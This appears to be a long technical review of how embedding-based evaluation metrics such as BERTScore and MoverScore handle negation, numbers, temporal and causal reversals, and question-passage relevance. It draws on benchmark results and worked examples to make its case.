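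In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a BERTScore of 0.97 for "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" against the same sentence with 20%. This gives a rough upper limit on how much the changed number shifts the tokens around it. If the tokenizer splits the sentence into eight tokens, their similarity scores fall by a total of about 8 × 0.03 = 0.24. Even if the changed number lost nothing, the other seven tokens would lose only about 0.034 each on average. The true shift is probably smaller, but a whole-sentence score doesn't show how the loss divides between the number and its neighbors.

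### Why opposites and numbers have similar embeddings

The drop in score also depends on s′, the cosine between the right word and the wrong one, which is often high. BERT learns its embeddings largely by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Both "rose" and "fell" fit in "Revenue ___ by 4%", so training tends to give them similar embeddings. Opposites generally fit the same gaps because they share a topic and a grammatical role. Numbers are even more interchangeable, because almost any number could follow "Revenue rose by".

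Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, list earlier findings that BERT is insensitive to negation in some settings, captures little about opposites, represents numbers imprecisely and handles names unreliably. They caution that those studies used BERT in other ways, so it is hard to predict how the flaws affect BERTScore.

Zhao and colleagues likewise blamed names and numbers for MoverScore's weak results on restaurant and hotel replies, but did not test that explanation separately.

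BERTScore can also give a low score to a correct text that states a measurement in different units. Among the translations that Zhang and colleagues examined, it gave a low score to one that had "5ft 11in" where the reference had "1.80 metres", but a high score to one that had "Tuesday" instead of "Monday".

### MOCHA's minimal pairs

The most direct evidence for reading comprehension comes from *MOCHA*. Chen and colleagues worried that its candidates were too easy to score, because the models of the time rarely gave good answers to some of the questions. So they wrote 200 minimal pairs by hand, 50 for each of the four datasets with freely written answers. Each pair has two similar candidates, one with a higher human score. A metric gets a point for preferring the better candidate and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 50%.

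In one negation pair, Skylar has told Quinn's friend a secret that Quinn wanted to keep. The question is what Quinn will want to do next, and the reference answer is "be angry". "Quinn will be mad at Skylar" has a human score of 5, and "Quinn will not be mad at Skylar" has a 1. In a pair about semantic roles (who does what to whom), Taylor has given Kendall a raise and a promotion. The question is how to describe Taylor, and the reference is "As someone who appreciates what Kendall does". "Taylor appreciates Kendall" scores 5, and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" scores 1.

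In the negation pair, adding "not" can raise BERTScore. With the made-up cosines used earlier, "be" matches "be" at 0.95, "mad" matches "angry" at 0.80, and the other four words each have a best match of 0.40. Precision is then 0.558. Adding a "not" with a best match of 0.40 lowers precision to 0.536, but adding one with a best match of 0.60 raises it to 0.564. Any added word raises precision if its best match is above the average for the other words, regardless of how it changes the meaning.

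These are the percentages of pairs in which each metric preferred the better answer:

| Metric | NarrativeQA | MCScript | CosmosQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 53 | 54 | 52 | 55 |
| ROUGE-L | 53 | 57 | 53 | 53 |
| METEOR | 60 | 62 | 57 | 53 |
| BERTScore | 70 | 58 | 74 | 62 |
| BERT trained on sentence similarity | 70.6 | 70 | 59.3 | 66.6 |
| LERC | 80 | 87.3 | 72.6 | 81.3 |

BERTScore averaged 66%, against 80.3% for LERC, the metric trained on *MOCHA*'s human scores. The word-matching metrics did little better than guessing, which is what one would expect when both candidates share about as many words with the reference. (The published averages for ROUGE-L and METEOR, 61.2 and 54, don't match their rows, which average 54 and 58.)

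BERTScore thus detects something that word matching misses, though it still picks the worse answer in about a third of the pairs. With 50 pairs per dataset, a figure can easily be seven points off by chance. BERTScore's 58% on MCScript is therefore compatible with guessing, and its small lead over LERC on CosmosQA could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues don't break the results down by type of edit. The pairs include other types, such as word sense, where "individualistic" is a good answer for the reference "independent" and "nonpartisan" is a bad one. BERTScore may do better or worse on those than on negation.

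Swapped roles also occur in answers that were not written as tests. In *MOCHA*, the reference answer "They are watching the Olympics" is paired with the candidate "The Olympics are watching", which people scored 2.

Training on human scores doesn't remove the problem either. LERC, which is trained this way, was tested on a question about a woman who gives a neighbor's dog poisonous pellets, and it scored the answer "kind" 4.32 out of 5 when the reference was "mean". It also gave a full 5 to the answer "19" when a character's age should have been 18, while BLEU-1 correctly gave that answer 0.

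### Near-copies against paraphrases

*MOCHA*'s pairs compare two short answers that both differ noticeably from the reference. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tests the harder case from the calculation above, where a metric must choose between a correct paraphrase and a wrong near-copy. Chen and Eger took a reference sentence, found or generated a paraphrase of it, and made a copy of the reference with one kind of error. A good metric should prefer the paraphrase. In one example, the reference is about bilateral trade of more than $100 billion a year. The paraphrase has "one hundred billion dollars", and the faulty copy has "$814 billion".

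The table gives the percentage of cases in which each metric preferred the paraphrase, averaged over errors of meaning. These include wrong numbers, names and pronouns; negation; and added, missing or mismatched words.

| Metric | Translation data | Summary data |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 28.7 | 11.7 |
| MoverScore | 46.9 | 25.1 |
| BERTScore | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Metric based on inference | 92.1 | 90.5 |

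The last metric uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and its results show that the paraphrases can be distinguished from the faulty copies. MoverScore scored the faulty copy higher than the paraphrase more often than not, and in three quarters of the summary cases. Chen and Eger ran MoverScore with a small BERT model and BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, so this doesn't show that transport is worse than greedy matching. But MoverScore's model had extra training on sentence inference, which was evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

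Most of the standard metrics performed particularly poorly on names, numbers and pronouns. For one reference sentence about President George W. Bush, BERTScore gave 0.980 to a correct paraphrase and 0.982 to a copy that replaced "he" with "she".

Two further results fit the dilution explanation. The metrics failed more often when the paraphrase differed more from the reference. When Chen and Eger put a wrong number and a negation into the same sentence, accuracy rose by an average of 28 points, because the faulty copy now differed from the reference in more places.

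Hanna and Bojar found the same pattern in real translation errors. Their data contain a faulty machine translation of each German sentence, a human correction of it, and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore ranked the correction above the faulty version at least 97% of the time for every type of error. They then used the correction as the reference and tested whether BERTScore ranked the independent translation above the faulty version, which shares most of its words with the correction. Accuracy fell to between 44% and 50% for every type of error except untranslated words, where it was 73%. BLEU's accuracy was below 13%.

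Shared wording can affect BERTScore far more than correctness does. Hanna and Bojar also used sentences by learners of English that several people had corrected independently. Sentences with five remaining errors had an average rescaled BERTScore of 0.812 against another person's correction of the same sentence, while pairs of correct translations in the German data averaged only 0.587. The texts are different, but the comparison suggests that shared wording raises BERTScore considerably. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) also found that BERT-based metrics, like BLEU and ROUGE, are substantially sensitive to word overlap.

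### When the metrics do detect the error

Results look much better when the only choice is between a text and a damaged version of the same text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added one kind of error in increasing amounts to human translations and summaries, and checked whether the average score kept falling. The errors included negated sentences and swapped names, nouns and verbs. For example, one swap turned a visit to an office in Boston and a talk about Paris into a visit to Paris and a talk about Boston.

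The tests included both BERTScore and MoverScore, and neither appears among the listed failures for negation or swaps. BERTScore failed most clearly on summaries with the end cut off, because its precision rose as the text got shorter and canceled the fall in recall.

These results are consistent with Chen and Eger's, because He and colleagues' tests count any fall in the average as a pass, even one of 0.007. The swaps also show that contextual embeddings do shift, since a score built on fixed word embeddings could not have changed. Similarly, Chen and Eger report that on DEMETR, a collection of deliberately damaged translations, recent metrics mostly preferred the undamaged version more than 95% of the time. According to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), BERTScore had the best results in the original DEMETR study at detecting negation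 and opposites.

BERTScore also does well when an error changes the main content. Hanna and Bojar found that, on a set of German-to-English test sentences, it ranked a good translation above the bad ones in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It was right every time when the error came from an ambiguous word but only 43% of the time for function words (small grammatical words), though some of these categories contain very few sentences. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translations of emotional text, found that the metrics clearly marked down nonsense, but that BERTScore did not adequately reflect when one word was changed to its exact opposite.

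The easier test is relevant to marking answers only if all the candidates have nearly the same wording. Real candidates come from different models or people and are phrased differently, so a metric often has to compare a correct answer in new words with a wrong answer that closely follows the reference's wording.

### Numbers in financial text

For *FinNuE*, Huang and colleagues collected 9,227 sentences from company filings, financial news and social media, and made versions with one number changed. In their first test, BERTScore rated the version with the nearest number as more similar to the original than the version with the farthest number in 92% of cases when the changes were random, and in 83% when they followed a rule, such as shifting a date or adding a decimal place. The embeddings therefore contain some information about the size of numbers.

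BERTScore did worse when Huang and colleagues compared changes in two different sentences, where the smaller change should get the higher score. It was right 67% of the time for random changes, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, for rule-based ones. A version of BERT trained further on financial documents did no better. This second test is somewhat unfair because Huang and colleagues measure a change by the plain difference between the two numbers. Adding $1,000 to a revenue of millions therefore counts as a bigger change than doubling a $10 share price, and a careful reader might well disagree.

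In an example with three sentences about revenue growth, BERTScore gives 0.9639 to the pair with increases of 3.56% and 4%, and 0.9764 to the pair with 4% and 40%, although 4% is much closer to 3.56% than to 40%. The tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so the sentence containing it has two extra pieces that need a match. The order of the scores probably reflects how the numbers are written more than their size.

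Huang and colleagues also suggest that greedy matching pairs "4" with "40" because they share a digit. A simpler explanation is that both are numbers in the same position in otherwise identical sentences, and optimal transport would pair them too.

In reading comprehension, it would not be enough for a metric to score closer numbers higher. If the reference is "2%", then "3%" and "20%" are usually both wrong. A metric could rank "3%" above "20%" and still give both scores near 0.97, which is higher than many correct paraphrases would get.

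### Conclusions from negated evidence

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested longer texts. Seven language models wrote the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In one condition the models received the abstracts of those studies, and in another the same abstracts with the factual claims reversed. All seven models turned the reversed claims into coherent but false conclusions.

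A panel of three LLM judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. Gemini Flash 2.5 averaged 3.16 with the true abstracts and 1.01 with the negated ones. Its average BERTScores were 0.855 and 0.845, respectively. For five of the other six models, BERTScore was slightly higher with the negated abstracts, and for the sixth it was the same. None of the differences was larger than the standard error of the averages, so BERTScore essentially did not distinguish the true conclusions from the false ones.

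Negation is probably only part of the explanation. Ha and colleagues also had the models write conclusions without any abstracts. Medical annotators rated Gemma's conclusions about one point higher when it had the true abstracts, but its BERTScore was slightly lower with them (0.840) than without (0.845). All of these conclusions discuss the same treatments and diseases as the published ones, and this shared vocabulary seems to have largely determined the score.

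## Temporal and causal questions

A wrong answer to a question about time or cause often contains nearly the same words as the right one. It may have "before" instead of "after", or swap cause and effect.

### Kinds of temporal and causal question

Temporal questions can ask for the order of events, a date, or a length of time. The answer may also be true only at a certain time, as with "Who was president in 1994?" Causal questions can ask for an event's cause, its effect, or what would have happened otherwise.

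The examples in the table are based on the passage about Mara, who closed her bakery after a flood in 2011, and her nephew Tom, who opened a bookshop in the building in 2014. The numbers in brackets are token F1 scores. The right answers in the last column share no words with the references, so their F1 is 0.

| Question | Reference | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: When did Tom open the bookshop? | after Mara closed the bakery | before Mara closed the bakery (0.75) | once his aunt had shut her shop |
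| Date: When was the flood? | in 2011 | in 2014 (0.50) | three years before the bookshop opened |
| Duration: How long after the flood did the bookshop open? | about three years | about two years (0.67) | roughly 36 months |
| True at one time: What was in the building at the end of 2014? | a bookshop run by Tom | a bakery run by Mara (0.50) | Mara's nephew sold books there |
| Cause: Why did the bakery close? | the bakery closed because the flood ruined the ovens | the flood ruined the ovens because the bakery closed (1.00) | water had wrecked Mara's equipment |
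| Effect: What did the flood lead to? | Mara closed the bakery | Mara opened the bakery (0.67) | her business shut down |
| Otherwise: What would have happened without the flood? | Mara would have kept the bakery open | Mara would not have kept the bakery open (0.92) | her business might still be running |

Exact match gives all fourteen answers 0. BERTScore gives the right answers some credit, but probably less than the wrong ones. The first row can be scored with the same made-up cosines as before: 0.95 for the same word, 0.80 for close counterparts and 0.40 for everything else. In the wrong answer, "before" matches "after" at 0.80 and the other four words match themselves, so F is 0.92. If "once", "aunt", "shut" and "shop" in the right answer all count as close counterparts of words in the reference, recall is 0.72, precision is 0.63 and F is only 0.67. With equal word weights, the mover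 distance is 0.38 for the wrong answer and 0.83 for the right one.

Idf weights may make this worse. In a test set full of temporal questions, many references contain "before" or "after", so idf gives these words little weight. Common stopword lists also include "before", "after" and "because". MoverScore's settings for summaries remove stopwords, so the reference in the first row and the wrong answer both become "Mara closed bakery".

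Dates and durations have the problems with numbers and units described earlier. Answers that are true only at a certain time pose a different problem. If the reference answer is a bookshop, the candidate "A bakery run by Mara" may be wrong only because the question is not about 2010. Neither metric uses the question, which contains the year, so the score depends entirely on how similar the two answers are.

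### "A because B" and "B because A"

In the introduction to their paper, Zhang and colleagues criticize BLEU for only mildly penalizing a swap of cause and effect, such as "A because B" instead of "B because A". The penalty is especially mild when A and B are long. They argue that contextual embeddings are trained to capture word order and links between distant words.

The table's cause row supports their point about BLEU. The reference has eight pairs of neighboring words, and the wrong answer shares all but one of them, with "ovens because" in place of "closed because". ROUGE-L does better, giving the wrong answer 0.56, because the longest sequence of words they share, "the flood ruined the ovens", covers only five of the nine words.

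But a metric must also distinguish changes of order that matter from those that don't. "Because the flood ruined the ovens, the bakery closed" also reorders the clauses, but it is correct. It shares seven of eight word pairs with the reference and has a ROUGE-L score of 0.67. A metric that penalized every change of order would mark down this answer along with the wrong one.

The problem is clearest when two changes cancel out. Suppose that the reference is "the flood came before the bakery closed". Replacing "before" with "after" makes it false, and so does swapping the two clauses. Making both changes produces a true sentence again. With the made-up cosines, the scores are:

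| Candidate | Correct | Token F1 | BERTScore F | Mover distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the flood came after the bakery closed | no | 0.80 | 0.929 | 0.361 |
| the bakery closed before the flood came | no | 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.316 |
| the bakery closed after the flood came | yes | 0.80 | 0.929 | 0.361 |

The right answer scores the same as one wrong answer and lower than the other. With real contextual embeddings, swapping the clauses would also lower some of the cosines. If the losses from the two changes added up, the right answer would score lowest, because it differs from the reference in both respects. It could score highest only if the embeddings reflected the order of the events themselves, so that the second change undid the effect of the first. The same applies to causes, since "A because B" means roughly the same as "B, so A".

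### The word-scrambling test

The BERTScore paper doesn't test sentences whose clauses are swapped around "because". Its closest evidence comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs that have the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A program labels each word or name in a sentence by type, then rearranges them so that places replace places and adjectives replace adjectives. A language model selects the versions that sound natural. Five people judged whether each pair were paraphrases, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

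Zhang and colleagues used a part of this dataset based on Quora questions. They report 667 sentences, while the PAWS paper lists 677 pairs. They scored each pair with several metrics and calculated the AUC for separating paraphrases from non-paraphrases. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary pairs of Quora questions.

| Method | Ordinary pairs | Scrambled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
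| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| CharacTER (counts edits, mostly of letters) | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F with idf | 0.777 | 0.693 |
| BERT trained on ordinary pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT trained on both kinds | – | 0.831 |

BERTScore did better than every other metric not trained on paraphrases, and its precision and recall gave almost the same results as F. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L were close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. These results support the claim that contextual embeddings contain some information about order.

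This support is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues describe BERTScore's drop from ordinary to scrambled pairs as slight, but its AUC falls from 0.761 to 0.685, which cuts its margin over guessing by 29%. CharacTER uses no embeddings and has no information about meaning, yet it reaches 0.650. Much of the difference between paraphrases and non-paraphrases in this dataset must therefore show in how much of the text moved, and BERTScore may be picking up some of that too. With so few pairs, each AUC also has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so BERTScore's lead of 0.035 over CharacTER could partly be chance.

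The results for trained BERT models suggest that BERTScore is limited mainly by how it uses BERT. After training on ordinary pairs, BERT did worse than guessing on scrambled ones, presumably because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of paraphrase. When its training included scrambled pairs, it reached 0.831. Zhang, Baldridge and He found that a model that ignores word order couldn't learn the distinction even from such examples. BERT evidently can learn it, but comparing its embeddings by cosine recovers only part of what it can learn.

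None of this tests causal direction. Swapping "New York" and "Florida" gives each name new neighbors, so that "from" now comes before "Florida". When two clauses are swapped around "because", almost every word keeps its neighbors and only its relation to "because" changes. Its embedding probably shifts less, so BERTScore may well do worse on swapped causes than on PAWS. This is an inference, and the PAWS results aren't broken down by type of swap.

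PAWS contains temporal swaps. In one pair based on Wikipedia, the first sentence puts the *Taunton Castle* in Rio de Janeiro on August 1 and in Penang on October 31, and the second swaps the dates. BERT trained on ordinary Quora pairs classified the two as paraphrases, while BERT with PAWS training did not. BERTScore's developers didn't use the Wikipedia part of PAWS, and MoverScore's developers ran no comparable test.

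### Why order in the embeddings has little effect on the score

Other research confirms that BERT's embeddings reflect word order. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) used probes, small classifiers trained here to identify a noun's grammatical role from its embedding. The test included sentences with their nouns swapped. In BERT's higher layers, the probes identified the roles correctly in both the normal and swapped versions, although the words were the same. A further test with locally scrambled sentences indicated that the result didn't depend only on whether a word came early or late.

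A distinction that a probe can read may still hardly affect a cosine. Suppose that an embedding has length 1 and that one of its coordinates, r, is positive for subjects and negative for objects. If a word changes from subject to object and nothing else in its embedding changes, the cosine between the old and the new embedding is

cos = (1 − r²) − r² = 1 − 2r².

For r = 0.1, this is 0.98. A probe could identify the word's role every time from the sign of r, but the word's match score in BERTScore would fall by only 0.02. BERTScore then averages this loss with those of the other words.

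BERT's predictions show a similar pattern. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested whether BERT gives a verb such as "served" a higher probability in a suitable sentence than in one with the roles reversed. The smaller BERT did so in 75% of cases and the larger in 86.4%. When the difference in probability had to be at least 0.01, the figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. BERT therefore usually favored the suitable sentence, but often only slightly. These are predictions of missing words rather than similarities between embeddings, so they support the point only by analogy.

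Further training can make a model more sensitive to word order. *Out of Order* (2020) describes BERT-based models as largely insensitive to word order after training on common language tasks. The researchers first trained RoBERTa to recognize sentences in which two random words were swapped, and then trained it on the tasks. These models were more sensitive to order and did better on SQuAD 2.0. Risch and colleagues showed that a different encoder can greatly improve BERTScore on answers, so an encoder trained this way might also help it detect when an answer reverses cause and effect. That is a guess, since *Out of Order* didn't test similarity scores.

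### Ambiguous connectives and swapped dates

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a large collection of machine translation errors for testing metrics, includes a direct comparison of causal and temporal meaning. One test uses the English word "since", which can mean either "because" or "from the time that". The reference translation contains "since", while one candidate has "because" and the other has "from the time", so only the French or German original shows which candidate is right.

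Amrhein and colleagues report a version of Kendall's τ that compares only the right and the wrong candidate in each example. On 106 examples for each meaning, BERTScore's τ was 0.434 when the temporal meaning was right and −0.434 when the causal meaning was right. These values correspond to 76 and 30 correct rankings, so BERTScore ranked "from the time" higher in 76 of 106 cases whichever meaning was right. It couldn't distinguish the two situations because it doesn't use the original sentence.

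The same can happen with answers. "Since the flood" could be the reference answer to both "Why is the bakery closed?" and "How long has the bakery been closed?" The candidate "because of the flood" correctly answers only the first question, and "from the time of the flood" only the second. BERTScore and MoverScore would each rank the two candidates in the same order for both questions.

Giving a metric the missing text doesn't guarantee that the metric will use it. KG-BERTScore, a variant that compares the translation with the original and also matches names, had a τ of 0.453 for the causal meaning and 0.830 for the temporal one. But COMET-QE, a trained metric that also takes the original as input, had −1.000 and 0.981, so it scored the temporal meaning higher almost every time.

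Another test in *ACES* uses scrambled sentences in the style of PAWS. In one example, a spokesman was in Toronto in 1924, in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936. The wrong translation swaps Oslo and Zurich but otherwise stays close to the reference, while the right one matches each city to the correct date but is worded differently. Reference-based metrics had an average τ of only 0.05, meaning they ranked the right translation higher about 52% of the time. Metrics that used the original sentence instead of a reference averaged 0.23. The reference-based average covers several metrics, so BERTScore's result may differ.

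*ACES* also has a test for dates, where the reference might be "November", the correct translation "Nov." and the wrong one "August". BERTScore's average τ was −0.058, slightly worse than guessing, on a group of tests that includes this one along with tests for wrong numbers, names and units. The average doesn't show how BERTScore did on months alone.

### Reordered events in stories and summaries

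*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests metrics for story generation using almost exactly the changes that matter for temporal and causal questions. It alters human-written stories by swapping a cause with its effect, reversing two successive events, or changing words such as "after" to "before". A good metric should score the original higher than the altered version.

The test included only metrics that need no reference. A metric like BERTScore would have compared the original story with itself and automatically given it a perfect score. The results are therefore not direct evidence about BERTScore or MoverScore, but they show that the task is hard. On five-sentence stories, the highest correlation between a metric's scores and the labels marking stories as original or altered was 0.157 for causal changes and 0.201 for temporal ones. Both came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, which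 scored each story by how predictable its text was.

Guan and colleagues tested BERTScore on stories written by models. One test measured how well it separated reasonable stories from ones that people had marked as having conflicting logic. The correlation was 0.063 on the short stories and 0.019 on longer ones, neither statistically significant. The samples were small, with 39 and 83 illogical stories. A good story also doesn't have to resemble the reference story, so BERTScore would probably have done badly even if it had no difficulty with logic.

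*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) defines "discourse link errors" in summaries as wrong connections between statements, including events in the wrong order. It groups them with unclear or incorrect pronouns as discourse errors. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) used FRANK's 2,250 labeled summaries to test three metrics, including a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the full article. All three generally did worst on discourse errors, though BERTScore had some success with them on XSum, a collection of very short news summaries. Because discourse errors include pronoun errors, this result is only weak evidence of how well the metrics detect errors about time and cause.

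### Evidence from reading comprehension

Questions with a date in them don't always test whether a model understands time. In *Context Matters*, Schumacher, Haji and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as which college's freshmen won the Temple Challenge Cup in 2001. GPT-3.5 wrote a passage for each question, and the researchers made a second version in which every date was false. They scored answers by token F1 and by whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response. They set aside a trained equivalence classifier whose scores mostly followed answer length.

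False dates made little difference to some models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on a mixture of good and bad passages, included the reference answer in 79.7% of its answers with the true dates and 78.7% with the false ones. The answer was usually a name that was still in the passage, so the model could find it without checking the year. An answer can therefore match the reference perfectly even if the model ignored the temporal part of the question, and comparing the two texts would not reveal this.

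The two scores also ranked the models differently. With the true dates, GPT-3.5's answers contained the reference 85.7% of the time, but their average F1 was 0.243. Another version of Llama 3, trained on relevant passages, scored 80.7% and 0.870. GPT-3.5 probably wrote longer answers, which lowers precision. BERTScore would probably rank the two models as F1 does, for the same reason, but Schumacher and colleagues didn't include it.

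The closest evidence on causal questions comes from ROPES, where BERTScore agreed less with human judges than token F1 did. But many ROPES answers are labels such as "tip A", so the lower agreement may be due to the labels rather than the causal content. None of these studies reports BERTScore or MoverScore separately for reading comprehension questions about order, duration, cause or effect. The claim that both metrics overrate reversed answers to such questions is an inference from their formulas and from the tests on translations and scrambled sentences. The effect on a system's average score depends on how often the system reverses events or causes, which those tests don't measure.

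Some researchers avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions. In *MRCEval*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) took 200 questions on temporal reasoning from an existing dataset, kept each correct answer as one option and had GPT-4o write three wrong ones. Scoring then doesn't require comparing texts. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 75.5% right. But choosing an option is a different task from writing an answer, and a model may find the right option by ruling out the others. *MRCEval* also has a category called "counterfactual", but its questions test whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it has learned, not whether it can work out what would have happened otherwise.

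## Relevance of passages to questions, including multi-hop questions

An answer and its reference are usually of similar length, but a passage may be ten or twenty times as long as the question. Even in a relevant passage, most of the words may have nothing to do with the question. Some questions also need facts from several passages, none of which is enough alone. BERTScore and MoverScore can score any question and passage, but the difference in length and the spread of facts across passages make the scores hard to interpret.

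### A short question and a long passage

If the question is the reference and the passage is the candidate, BERTScore's recall depends on the best match in the passage for each word of the question. Any passage that contains those words therefore gets a high recall, whether or not it answers the question.

For example, "Nobody knew why Mara did not close the bakery on Sundays" contains all six words of "Why did Mara close the bakery?" With the made-up cosines used earlier (0.95 for the same word, 0.80 for close counterparts and 0.40 for everything else), its recall is 0.95. "A flood ruined the ovens, so she closed the bakery" answers the question, but its recall is only

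(2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.40) / 6 = 0.717.

Adding text to a passage can't lower BERTScore recall as long as the existing embeddings stay about the same, because each question word keeps its old best match and may get a better one. So a whole book would score at least as high as any paragraph in it.

Precision has the opposite problem because it averages over all the words in the passage. If ten words of a 100-word passage match the question at 0.95 and the other ninety at 0.40, precision is 0.455. A passage whose words all match at 0.40 scores 0.40, so the useful passage scores only 0.055 higher.

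MoverScore behaves like precision here, since all of the passage's weight has to move to the question. Suppose that 10% of the weight is in a relevant sentence, at a distance of 0.3 from the question, and the rest is at 0.9. The total distance is

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84,

compared with 0.90 for a useless passage. A passage that stays on the topic without ever answering the question might be at a distance of 0.80 throughout, and would therefore score better than the useful one. With these distances, the useful passage comes out ahead only if more than a sixth of it is relevant. Repetition also costs extra, as it did for "tip tip B", because a passage that keeps repeating Mara's name has to send much of that weight to other words.

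One could instead score each sentence separately and keep the best score. That removes most of the length problem when a single sentence answers the question, although the sentence about Sundays would still have the higher recall. Scoring sentences separately doesn't help when the answer depends on several of them.

### QRelScore

The closest evidence on how well the scores reflect relevance comes from question generation, in which a program writes a question to fit a given passage and answer. Researchers usually score the generated question by comparing it with a reference question written by a person. *QRelScore* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a passage about *Common Sense*, a liberal student newspaper first published in 1987. The reference question is "when was Common Sense published for the first time?"

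| Candidate question | Sound | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| who was Common Sense published for the first time? | no | 0.998 |
| when was Common Sense first published? | yes | 0.791 |
| in what year did Common Sense begin publication? | yes | 0.671 |
| in what year did the student liberal newspaper begin publication? | yes | 0.291 |
| when did the observer begin to show a conservative bias? | yes | 0.265 |

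The question with the highest score has no answer. The question about "the student liberal newspaper" scores only 0.291 because only the passage connects that phrase with *Common Sense*. The last question is about a different event with the same answer. The order of the scores is as expected, but the exact figures are a little odd. Values as low as 0.265 suggest that Wang and colleagues rescaled BERTScore, but in that case changing one word out of nine should lower the score by more than 0.002.

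QRelScore, the metric that Wang and colleagues propose, compares the question with the passage instead of a reference question. It has two parts:

- Word matching. BERT processes the question and the passage together, and each question word gets its best match in the passage. The metric weights each cosine by BERT's attention, a number that reflects how strongly one word affects the embedding of another, and averages the results over all 12 layers.
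- Prediction. GPT-2 computes the log-probability of the passage alone (L₀) and after the question (L₁). The score is max(0, (L₁ − L₀)/|L₀|). If the question raises the log-probability from −200 to −190, the score is 0.05.

Both parts are rescaled using random pairs, and the final score is their harmonic mean. Word matching alone has trouble with small changes to a question. For a passage in which Jack drives his car to the bazaar to buy milk and honey, it gave 0.905 to a question about where he bought them and 0.816 to "Where did Jack buy his car?", which the passage doesn't answer.

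Five volunteers rated 800 generated questions, 400 based on SQuAD and 400 on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. The volunteers rated relevance by judging whether a question was consistent with the passage and had the given answer. For a separate test, Wang and colleagues produced 10,000 paraphrases of questions from both datasets and 10,000 altered versions with a swapped name, a swapped pronoun or a negation. The table gives Pearson correlations with the relevance ratings and the AUC for separating paraphrases from altered questions.

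| Method | Relevance, SQuAD | Relevance, HotpotQA | AUC, SQuAD | AUC, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.698 | 0.527 |
| BERTScore | 0.305 | 0.272 | 0.740 | 0.575 |
| MoverScore | 0.320 | 0.289 | 0.751 | 0.588 |
| BERTScore with the passage as reference | 0.372 | 0.324 | 0.788 | 0.630 |
| QRelScore | 0.428 | 0.397 | 0.844 | 0.690 |
| BERT trained on the altered questions | – | – | 0.943 | 0.801 |

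BERTScore agreed better with the volunteers' ratings when it compared the question with the passage than with a reference question, despite the difference in length. The volunteers were rating questions, not passages. If a question's words have no counterpart in the passage, the question is probably off the subject, and word matching can detect that. Choosing the useful passage from several on the same subject is a different and harder task.

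In a small test on passages, Wang and colleagues also replaced the best-match rule in QRelScore's word-matching part with optimal transport, and the correlation with relevance on SQuAD fell from 0.412 to 0.395. The drop fits the calculation above, though it is small.

The paper defines its relevance ratings inconsistently. In the main text, 1 means relevant and 2 means irrelevant, but the appendix reverses this. The appendix is probably right, because the discussion of the results treats 2 as the better rating and the correlations would otherwise have the wrong sign.

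From SQuAD to HotpotQA, AUC fell by 0.165 for BERTScore, 0.163 for MoverScore and 0.142 for the trained BERT classifier. The HotpotQA examples were harder for every method, so the drop doesn't show that BERTScore and MoverScore have particular trouble with multi-hop questions. The alterations were ordinary swaps and negations, and none broke a step of reasoning, for example by changing the fact that connects two paragraphs. The correlations with relevance fell by only about 0.03 or 0.04 for most metrics, and different programs had written the questions for the two datasets.

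QRelScore can also give low scores to relevant questions that require reasoning. It gave 0.206 to a question about which position scored the shortest touchdown of a football game, although the volunteers gave the question almost full marks. The passage mentions a touchdown by "RB Cecil Sapp", so a reader has to know that RB means running back to answer the question.

### RQUGE and QAScore

*RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) tests a question by answering it. A question-answering model reads the passage and the candidate question, and a second model, trained on human scores from *MOCHA*, scores the resulting answer against the expected one from 1 to 5. If the question is sound, the two answers should agree, however the question is worded.

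In one example, the reference question is where some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe are. BERTScore gives 0.96 to a version that has "West-Central Europe" instead and can't be answered from the passage, and 0.52 to a correct paraphrase.

Three volunteers rated 600 questions based on SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MS MARCO, where the answers are longer. Mohammadshahi and colleagues also repeated the test with paraphrased and altered SQuAD questions. Their results for BERTScore and MoverScore can be set beside those of Wang and colleagues:

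| Metric | Relevance, QRelScore study (SQuAD) | Relevance, RQUGE study (three datasets) | AUC, QRelScore study (SQuAD) | AUC, RQUGE study (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.740 | 0.408 |
| MoverScore | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.751 | 0.180 |
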